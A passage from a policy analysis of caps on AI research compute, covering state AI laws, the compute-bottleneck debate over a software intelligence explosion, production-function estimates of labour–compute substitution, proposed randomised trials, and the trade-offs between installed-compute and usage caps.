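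A test based on total R&D compute would cover such a company, but it would only determine which companies have duties, so a regulator would still need a separate rule requiring the company to report how it used its chips. New York might be able to add such a rule by regulation, since the amended law gives its Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm also warns that the state laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

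Illinois has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, under confidentiality rules. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework and disclosures. Those requirements don't make developers report research compute, so an auditor could find a developer compliant without learning how much of its computing fleet was used to develop the next model.

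## The compute bottleneck argument

Whether it matters that the law leaves out research compute depends on how much research would slow down with less of it. The main reason to expect a large slowdown is an argument that researchers at Epoch AI, among others, have raised against the idea of a software intelligence explosion. It has four premises:

1. AI research needs both thinking and experiments.
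2. Automation multiplies the thinking, because a developer can run many copies of a capable model.
3. The stock of chips is fixed in the short run.
4. Thinking cannot fully replace experiments.

If all four hold, adding researchers speeds up research less than proportionally, and eventually hardly at all. If a fixed stock of chips holds research back, a cap that leaves researchers with fewer chips should hold it back further.

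Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, rejects the argument but first sets out the sceptic's case. Machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run an experiment to know whether an idea works. They can make better use of their chips, but only up to a point, and after that extra agents have to wait for compute. Even a steady pace of progress would be hard to maintain, because each new idea takes more experiments than the last.

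### The production function and its ceiling

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the research rate, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. K and L are scaled to equal 1 today, so Y also equals 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. From today's levels, 1 per cent more compute raises Y by about α per cent.

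The parameter ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. It can take any value up to 1, where the two are perfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a higher ρ means easier replacement. At ρ = 0 the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α). When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one reduces the value of the other.

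Negative values also put a ceiling on the research rate. If ρ is below zero, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with unlimited labour only the compute term is left:

maximum Y = (αK^ρ)^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) × K

With α = 0.5 and K = 1, the ceiling is 2 when ρ = −1, so an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would only double the pace. Davidson calculates a ceiling of 32 for ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 for ρ = −0.1. There is no ceiling when ρ is zero or higher. Because the ceiling is proportional to K, cutting experiment compute to 30 per cent of its original level lowers the ceiling by 70 per cent.

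Suppose agents raise research labour tenfold while experiment compute stays the same. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the research rate is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.82. If a cap then cuts experiment compute to 30 per cent, the rate becomes 1/(0.5/0.3 + 0.5/10), or about 0.58. That is 68 per cent lower, and slower than before the agents arrived. The same calculation for other values of ρ gives:

| ρ | σ | Ceiling before the cap | Rate with ten times the labour | Rate after the cap | Loss |
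|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.58 | 68% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.45 | 0.98 | 60% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 2.77 | 1.28 | 54% |
| 0 | 1 | None | 3.16 | 1.73 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 2 | None | 4.33 | 3.44 | 21% |

Without the extra labour, the loss from the same cap would be 54 per cent at ρ = −1 and 40 per cent at ρ = 0.5. Automation therefore makes a cap on experiments more effective if the inputs are complements and less effective if they are substitutes.

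A cap on experiments alone works best when ρ is well below zero, but in that case the existing stock of chips would already restrain an intelligence explosion. When ρ is above zero, an explosion is more likely and the cap does much less to slow it.

### Capping the agents as well

In the table, labour stays at ten after the cap because the cap covers only experiments. But agents also run on chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research labour as

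L = H + (A × K_inf)/c

H is human labour, A is the quality of the algorithms, K_inf is the compute that runs the agents, and c is the compute that one agent needs.

A cap on all R&D compute reduces K and K_inf together. If agents do all the research, H is zero and labour shrinks in proportion to K_inf. Multiplying both inputs by a fraction s gives

[α(sK)^ρ + (1−α)(sL)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = s × [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ) = sY

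Cutting compute to 30 per cent therefore cuts the research rate to 30 per cent, whatever the value of ρ. This follows from the model, and nobody has observed it in a real company. It assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that halving every input halves the output. The rate recovers as better algorithms yield more labour per chip, but for any given quality of algorithms it stays at 30 per cent of what it would be without the cap.

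The effects of a cap on experiments and a cap on all R&D compute differ most when labour easily replaces experiments. At ρ = 0.5, the first cuts the research rate by 21 per cent and the second cuts it by 70 per cent. A regulator who doesn't know ρ has good reason to prefer the wider cap.

The wider cap, on total compute, also prevents a developer from offsetting its loss by reallocating chips. Under a cap on experiments alone, a developer can give the idle chips to its agents. Suppose it had divided its chips equally between experiments and agents, and that the Cobb-Douglas case holds. If the cap cuts its experiment compute to 30 per cent of the former level, it can run 1.7 times as many agents, which reduces the loss from 45 per cent to 29 per cent. Under a cap on total compute, a developer that has already found the best split gains nothing by changing it, because with constant returns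 the best split doesn't depend on the total.

This effect is smaller when humans do some of the research, because a compute cap doesn't reduce their number. If people supply half of the tenfold labour in the earlier example, cutting all R&D compute to 30 per cent reduces the research rate by 56 per cent at ρ = 0 and by 45 per cent at ρ = 0.5. People still direct most AI research, so a cap today would probably slow it by less than the earlier figure of 70 per cent. The effect would grow as agents took over more of the work.

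### When progress accelerates

The production function gives the research rate for a given amount of labour, but in a software intelligence explosion labour grows as software improves. Economists often describe the improvement with a model by Charles Jones:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^(1−β) × Y^λ

Here θ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. A 70 per cent drop in Y slows software progress by 70 per cent if λ = 1, but by only about 45 per cent if λ = 0.5.

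The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.2.

Suppose first that agents do all the research and need no experiments, so Y rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A, which is the rate of improvement divided by A, is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ > β, which is the same as r > 1.

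Acceleration is harder when experiment compute is fixed. In the Cobb-Douglas case, Y rises only with A^(1−α), so acceleration requires (1−α) × r > 1. With α = 0.5, r must exceed 2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts α at about two thirds, based on the share of research spending that goes to compute. At that value, r must exceed 3, and none of the paper's central estimates of r is that high.

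If ρ is negative, the ceiling on Y eventually stops the acceleration however large r is, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that exception fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI. If ρ is positive, labour can substitute for experiments and the condition is again r > 1.

An acceleration that eventually stops could still be dangerous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general test, which a developer passes if a 1 per cent improvement in its algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, counting every feedback loop. The result can change as AI advances. A developer might pass for some months, then run short of compute for experiments or of chips to run its agents, which the paper treats as separate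 bottlenecks.

None of these conditions depends on the size of the compute stock, so a cap that cuts compute once slows an explosion without preventing it. With full automation and λ = 1, cutting all R&D compute to 30 per cent makes every stage take 3.3 times as long, so six months of progress would take 20 months. If the cap covers only experiments and the number of agents per chip follows the same path of software improvement, the same progress would take 11 months in the Cobb-Douglas case with α = 0.5. Supporters of pacing want a cap because it would cause this kind of delay.

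In the Jones model, enough weak researchers are equal to one brilliant researcher, which is hard to believe of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. An explosion then requires that efficiency rise fast enough, so that the same chips do more of the work AI can already perform, and that the share of tasks only people can do shrink fast enough. People become the bottleneck if that share shrinks too slowly, and developers spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks if efficiency doesn't keep up.

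By Tadepalli's estimates, efficiency is the more likely obstacle because its returns are close to the threshold of 1. But the model includes only the compute that runs agents, not the compute used for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion that its two conditions allow.

### Davidson's objections

Davidson accepts that experiments matter but doubts that fixed compute would hold research back as much as the sceptics expect. One reason is that researchers could run smaller experiments. If agents learned to predict a large model's behaviour from very small models, researchers could test far more ideas on the same chips.

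Whitfill and Wu offer a way to see what this would achieve. In their alternative model, the second input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models:

E = x × K_res/K_train

K_res is research compute, K_train is the compute used to train the leading model, and x is the gain from extrapolation. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. Raising x by a factor of 3.3 would offset a cut in research compute to 30 per cent of its previous level. But a single improvement in x raises the ceiling without removing it. To remove it, agents would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller runs, and many improvements that work in small models disappear in large ones.

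Davidson's second reason is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Both labour and experiments then grow with A, even with a fixed number of chips. Under constant returns, Y grows in proportion to A, so the condition for acceleration is again r > 1 for every value of ρ. This is the most damaging objection to the bottleneck argument, because that argument assumes the scarce input is fixed.

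A sceptic can reply that developers need to test ideas on models close to the frontier, which keeps moving. On this view, better algorithms improve the final run as much as the experiments, so they cancel out of the ratio K_res/K_train. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute over the past ten years. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

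That history is less decisive than it looks, because a company that spends a hundred times more on its final runs can also spend a hundred times more on experiments. The number of near-frontier experiments at each leading company may therefore not have fallen much. The reply also holds only while developers keep making larger models. A developer that stopped at one size could run more full-sized tests as its algorithms improved.

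Better researchers could also choose better experiments. They might drop weak ideas before testing them, stop failing runs early and remove waste from the code. The economic estimates of ρ measure the effect of adding workers, but AI agents may also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. He finds it implausible that the speed-up has a ceiling below ten times, so he rejects values of ρ below about −0.3.

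Eight guesses are weak evidence, and Davidson says a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Good judgement can reduce the number of failed experiments, but someone still has to run the successful ones. Ho and Whitfill add that experiments take time and that some discoveries must come one after another, so even unlimited outstanding researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes. This delay comes partly from waiting, not just from a shortage of chips, so it would slow research with or without a cap.

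Davidson also distrusts the use of estimates from other industries. Epoch's researchers pointed to a study of US manufacturing that found an elasticity of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Such studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find easier substitution, because companies reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. Fast agents might be able to reorganise in days rather than the years a factory might need.

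A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of the note, raises a further objection based on the history of AI. Compute for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in 13 years, while research labour grew by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper, but the commenter thinks the opposite happened.

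This is good evidence against a strongly negative ρ when K means raw compute. It is weaker evidence when K means the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has changed far less. Direct estimates are inconclusive because Whitfill and Wu find that labour and compute are substitutes in one version of their model and complements in the other. The weakness of the manufacturing evidence doesn't favour either side, because a poor analogy is no reason to put ρ near zero.

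Davidson's last objection is that developers need only one route around the bottleneck. They might improve the programs that turn models into agents, or have models generate better training data, without running many large experiments. These routes could get around a cap on experiments, but a cap on all R&D compute would still cover them because both involve running models.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would therefore not hold back an explosion until its late stages. He tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year. He sees little difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. With α = 0.5, however, a thousandfold increase in labour raises the research rate about 32 times at ρ = 0 but only about 10 times at ρ =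 −0.2, so compute could start to limit research earlier than he suggests.

Even if Davidson is right about the explosion, a cap could still slow research considerably. Over his preferred range for ρ, and with ten times today's labour, cutting experiment compute to 30 per cent would reduce the research rate by 45 to 54 per cent. With a thousand times today's labour, the same cut would reduce it by 63 per cent at ρ = −0.2. If his second objection is right, these effects would weaken over time as experiments needed less compute.

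## Evidence on whether AI labour can replace experiments

Davidson's preferred range for ρ draws on surveys and on doubts about evidence from other industries. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution directly, using a decade of data from four leading AI developers. They got two estimates from the same data, one implying that labour replaces compute easily and the other that it can't replace compute at all.

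### Two answers from one dataset

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Each observation is one company in one year. The regressions use 27 observations, although the listed periods add up to only 25.

Whitfill and Wu infer the elasticity from what companies bought, without measuring research output. When chips get cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily use one in place of the other will buy much more compute per employee. If each company does its research as cheaply as it can, the production function implies

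ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use about 2 per cent more compute per employee.

All four quantities involve some guesswork. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from product and office staff. Company accounts give total pay at DeepMind for 2014 to 2023 and at OpenAI for 2016 to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

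The data on research compute are the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated each company's research compute in every year as a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train its notable models. Using the wrong ratio would not affect either of their two estimates if the true ratio was the same for every company and year, because multiplying every value of K by the same number changes only the constant. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

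In the first version of the model, the inputs to research are researchers and raw compute, and the estimated elasticity, σ, is 2.58. The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. This adds training compute to the regression, and σ drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but with a standard error of 0.18, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

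How much a cap would slow research depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With ten times today's labour and equal weights on the two inputs, a cap that cut experiment compute to 30 per cent of its current level would slow research by about 16 per cent if σ is 2.58 and by 70 per cent if it is zero.

The answers differ because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If compute becomes half as expensive while the leading model grows tenfold, a test at a hundredth of full size costs five times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute during the decade. Measured in FLOP, compute had become cheaper, and companies spend a larger share on a cheaper input when it can substitute for others. But if compute is measured in experiments, companies spent more on it even though it had become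 more expensive, which suggests they couldn't replace it with labour.

The second estimate also has a problem, because research compute is always a third of training compute in its data. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes (apart from any gain in extrapolating from smaller runs, which the model holds fixed). Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation. They argue that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute shouldn't change the estimate of σ. But training compute here is just three times research compute, so adding it could shift the estimate even then.

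Their robustness checks help only a little. The second version's estimates stay near or below zero in every check. The first version gives 2.64 without 2024, 2.30 for DeepMind alone and 1.49 for the years since 2020. With a different calculation of compute prices, it gives 0.89, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, inside Davidson's range. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but that description fits the 0.89 estimate poorly, because an elasticity below 1 indicates complements while the first version's other estimates indicate substitutes.

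The dataset can therefore support the claim that the answer depends on what researchers need from an experiment, but not a particular value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, reach a similar view. They conclude that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, and that nobody yet knows whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but perhaps not to the largest scales.

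### Returns to research, with and without compute

Other researchers have estimated r, the returns to research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report for Forethought, compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research inputs in several fields, and their estimates range from 1 to 4. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from data on computer vision and adjusts them for a future in which AI does all the research. Tadepalli collected these figures together with his own estimate, Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer chess, and two estimates by Ho and Whitfill.

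| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

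Most of the central values of r are above 1, the threshold for acceleration if there is no other bottleneck, but nearly all the ranges include 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that with r between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck, full automation would raise the pace of AI progress tenfold within about a year and a half. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the published ranges, 49 per cent of draws led to an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability, and his model leaves out experiment compute.

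Davidson and Houlden do include it. They simulate a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold while compute stays fixed. They assume that this first speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. After that, r determines whether progress accelerates or slows, and acceleration fades as software approaches its physical limits. They estimate that those limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, but say this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

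In about 60 per cent of the simulations, the company makes more than three years of AI progress in one year, and in about 20 per cent it makes more than ten. A year of progress means the progress made in a year at the recent pace, when growing compute and better software each contributed about half. Three years of progress from software alone therefore equals six years of recent software progress.

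The simulations assume that the elasticity of substitution, the most disputed number, is exactly 1. If ρ were instead −0.4 (an elasticity of about 0.7), as the study of US manufacturing implies, and the inputs had equal weights, 900 times the labour would raise the research rate less than fivefold, and no amount of extra labour could raise it sixfold. The median starting speed-up of 8 would then be impossible.

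Davidson and Houlden's value of 1.2 for r also depends on how they adjust for compute. In the original data, the efficiency of computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They double this to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because ideas will be harder to find by the time research is automated.

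The allowance for fixed experiment compute therefore lowers r by only a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill's critique lowers it by two thirds. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute was 59 per cent of the total. Counting only research staff, and including equity pay and a broader set of R&D costs, raises the share to about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill settle on 67 per cent. If a company spends its money well, that share is also the weight α on compute, so effective returns are a third of r when only labour grows. Their central estimates fall from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, both well below 1.

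If Davidson and Houlden had made the same threefold cut, their figure would have dropped from 4 to 1.3, and then to 0.75 after the adjustment for hardware scale. They cut less because, as Davidson also argues in his note on bottlenecks, the growth of compute did not let companies run more near-frontier experiments. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 1, because Whitfill and Wu found that near-frontier experiments are a strong complement to labour.

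The threefold cut is also uncertain. It comes from one company's budget in one year, and it disappears if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each experiment at the same rate as they increase the number of automated researchers. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40 per cent. With the budget-based weight of two thirds on compute, the Cobb-Douglas function predicts a slowdown of about 78 per cent. The researchers' guess corresponds to a weight of only about 0.22, which would reduce the language-model estimate to about 1.5 and leave the computer-vision estimate at almost 1. Whether effective returns exceed 1 therefore depends largely on whether the weight is based on the company's budget or the researchers' guesses.

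### Evidence from agents in 2026

By 2026 developers could observe how their agents affected research. Cunningham and colleagues used the few published figures to ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On their assumptions, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

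Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score recently raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return was probably even further below the threshold. They also think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

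Their paper also calculates the same return in a way that includes compute directly. The productivity gain per point equals the share of R&D spending that goes on running agents, multiplied by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older data put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, developers would have to spend about half of their R&D budget on running agents to reach the 15 per cent threshold. Developers don't publish this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, agents used at most 1 per cent of research compute at the start of the year. The hundredfold figure doesn't show whether agents reduced the need for experiments or increased it.

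Small tests suggest that a lack of skill often limits current agents before a lack of chips does. METR researchers had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. In a single run, the agent found improvements cheaply at first, then made almost no further progress once its costs, including chips for experiments, reached a few thousand dollars. After interviewing human contributors, the researchers estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, with returns that diminish much more slowly than the agent's. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that adding compute to run agents currently does little for research.

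*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that write whole research papers. The researchers repeated eight projects on H100s instead of slower chips, three times each, with matched budgets. The average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They concluded that the agents were limited by their ability to design experiments, not by compute. The study also found that automated reviewers overrate papers written by agents, so the scores are a rough guide, but this bias could hide a gain from the H100s only if it differed between chips.

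AI agents could save compute by planning better. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured the possible saving on nine research tasks, using a simulated chip that replays recorded jobs. The agents used only 52 per cent of their chip time for work the task needed. They used another 22 per cent for unneeded work and left the chip idle for the remaining 26 per cent. Perfect planning would therefore get about 1.9 times as much useful work from the same chips. The saving may be smaller in ordinary research, because *ComputeWise* kept only tasks on which agents persistently wasted time.

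A 1.9-fold gain is well short of the 3.3-fold gain needed to offset a cut in experiment compute to 30 per cent, and a company can make this gain only once. But the tasks fixed the question in advance, so the test excluded the most valuable way to save compute, recognising a bad idea without running an experiment.

### Why past data may not settle the question

Labour and compute grew together throughout the period these estimates cover. Staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic rose two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, and the total stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. Because both inputs were rising, it is hard to tell which one produced the progress. The estimates are therefore poor evidence about a software explosion, in which labour would multiply while compute stood still, or about a cap, which would cut compute while labour continued to grow.

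Growth in compute may also have influenced which algorithms researchers found. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that improvements in pre-training raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. This difference is consistent with two explanations. Algorithms may need larger runs to be useful, in which case software progress would slow under a cap even with unlimited researchers. Or companies may have looked for methods that suited large runs because they expected to have the chips, in which case they would look for methods that suit small runs under a lasting limit.

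A further difficulty is that Whitfill and Wu measured human labour. They assumed that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025, and their method relies on chips getting cheaper relative to people. An agent's wage is the cost of the chips it runs on. If a unit of AI labour needs c/A units of compute, it costs r × c/A, and its price relative to experiment compute is

w/r = (r × c/A)/r = c/A

AI agents and experiments both run on chips, so the price of chips does not affect the choice between them. That choice depends only on how much compute an agent needs to do a given amount of work. Repeating the regression on data from 2026 would therefore require knowing how developers divide their chips between agents and experiments, which developers keep private. Even then, agents might combine with experiments differently from human researchers, because they work faster than any person and never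 tire.

### Experiments that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues propose that developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the teams' progress. Whitfill and Wu plan their own randomised trials, and Ho and Whitfill recommend assigning compute budgets at random. Random assignment removes the main weakness of past data, which is that managers normally give more chips to the projects they expect to succeed.

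Assigning people this way is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. A developer could spend even less by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

The survey would struggle to distinguish the cases that matter. With equal weights, doubling labour alone multiplies the research rate by 1.33 at ρ = −1, by 1.41 at ρ = 0 and by 1.46 at ρ = 0.5, and no manager could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With ten times the labour, the rate is multiplied by 1.82, 3.16 and 4.33, differences that a trial might detect. A company can run such a trial by giving a team ten times as many agents, though adding that many people would be difficult.

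A useful trial would compare four groups of teams, combining few or many agents with full or reduced experiment compute. It would measure the percentage of progress that teams lose when their experiment compute is reduced. If teams with many agents lose more than teams with few, labour and experiments are complements, and a cap on experiments would become more effective as automation advances. If teams with many agents lose less, agents are replacing experiments, and a cap would also have to cover the chips that run agents. If both lose the same percentage, the Cobb-Douglas function is about right, and a cap on experiments would slow progress by the same fraction regardless of how many agents are running. The trial would need to meter the agents' chips separately, or teams with reduced experiment compute could make up the loss by running more agents.

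Ho and Whitfill also propose scaling experiments, which would test improvements discovered in small training runs in progressively larger ones. If most of the gains survive, researchers can learn from runs that use little compute, and a regulator would have to keep tightening a cap on experiments as agents learned to use smaller runs. If most of the gains vanish, large test runs are the bottleneck, and limiting those alone might slow research considerably. Very few organisations could carry out these experiments in full, because they need enough chips for a frontier-sized run.

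A trial lasting a few months would probably understate how well labour can replace compute, because teams need time to change their methods. Teams also copy one another, so if a well-supplied team finds a better algorithm and teams with less compute adopt it, the shortage of compute will look less harmful than it is. Results would also go out of date quickly. A trial with agents that can't design good experiments might show that extra agents add nothing, but a trial using a model released six months later could show the opposite. A regulator relying on such trials would therefore need developers to repeat them with each new generation of models.

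## Caps on installed compute and caps on compute use

Trials like these could show how strongly a limit would slow research, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to count the machines a developer has or the work those machines do. An installed-compute cap limits the chips or power capacity that a developer may own or rent at any one time. A usage cap limits how much compute a developer may use for a given purpose over a period, regardless of how much it has installed. The usage cap can be an absolute amount, such as a number of FLOP or chip-hours a year, or a percentage of the developer's total compute use.

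### The same target under each cap

Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents and uses 600,000 of them for R&D and 400,000 for customers. A regulator wants to cut R&D compute to 30 per cent of its present level, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. An absolute usage cap can set this limit directly at 1.58 billion chip-hours a year, which is what 180,000 chips provide when running continuously. To get the same result from an installed-compute cap, the regulator has to guess how the developer will divide its remaining chips between R&D and customers.

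| Rule | R&D | Customers | R&D if every chip switches to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Usage cap: 180,000 for R&D | 180,000 | 400,000 or more | 1,000,000, breaking the rule |
| Installed cap: 300,000 in all | 180,000 if the split stays the same | 120,000 | 300,000, within the rule |
| Installed cap: 180,000 in all | 180,000 at most | Whatever R&D leaves | 180,000, within the rule |

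An installed-compute cap of 300,000 chips meets the target only if the developer keeps its old split between research and customers. The developer could legally stop serving customers and use all 300,000 chips for research. To guarantee the target, a regulator would have to lower the cap to 180,000, and the developer could then serve customers only by giving up research that the regulator was willing to allow. The usage cap does not hurt customers and may help them, because it leaves the developer with 420,000 chips that it can no longer use for R&D.

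Those 420,000 chips are also the main weakness of a usage cap. A developer that decided to break out (abandon the limit and race ahead) could return to its old level of research without turning away any customers. It could start more agents and small experiments almost immediately, though a large training run would take longer to arrange. A developer under an installed-compute cap would first have to find more chips, which can take a year or more unless it pays high prices for short-term capacity.

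A usage cap also depends on someone labelling each job correctly, whereas an outsider can count chips and measure power draw without knowing what the chips are running. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use. They think intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and think those below 100 could be quite difficult to find. A developer would need ten thousand sites of 100 to hide a million H100-equivalents.

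The unit of an installed-compute cap matters too. OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than its power use in 2024 and 2025 because newer chips do more computation per watt, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Unlike a cap in H100-equivalents, a cap in megawatts would therefore allow more compute as developers replaced old chips.

### Renters, cloud companies and spare chips

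OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a cap on ownership alone would hardly affect them. Enforcing a cap that includes rented chips requires tracking rental contracts, which can quickly change how many chips a developer has. When Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in 2026, it gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of Epoch's median estimate of its total compute at the end of 2025. An observer watching for new buildings and power lines would have missed this increase.

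Cloud companies that run a developer's models for their own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's, create a bigger gap. Epoch AI estimates that counting those chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25 per cent, and by 50 per cent at most. If an installed-compute cap excluded these chips, a developer could send all its customers to a cloud partner and use all its own chips for research. Under a cap of a million, the developer in the example could raise its R&D compute from 600,000 to a million without adding a chip. If the cap included them, the developer would be responsible for chips it cannot redirect to research. A usage cap handles renting better because it also counts research done on rented chips.

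Either cap is harder to apply to a laboratory inside a cloud company. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, but Epoch guesses that Google DeepMind had access to less than half of them. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside companies as well as business users of Google's own Gemini models. A cap on Google's installed compute would restrict all of these customers too. If the cap applied to DeepMind alone, Google would decide which chips counted as DeepMind's, and the regulator would again be relying on labels. DeepMind could also break out faster than an independent company, because Google has millions of other chips. Meta's fleet is similarly mixed. Its systems for recommending posts and advertisements are large AI models, and by outside estimates they used roughly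 half of its compute in mid-2025.

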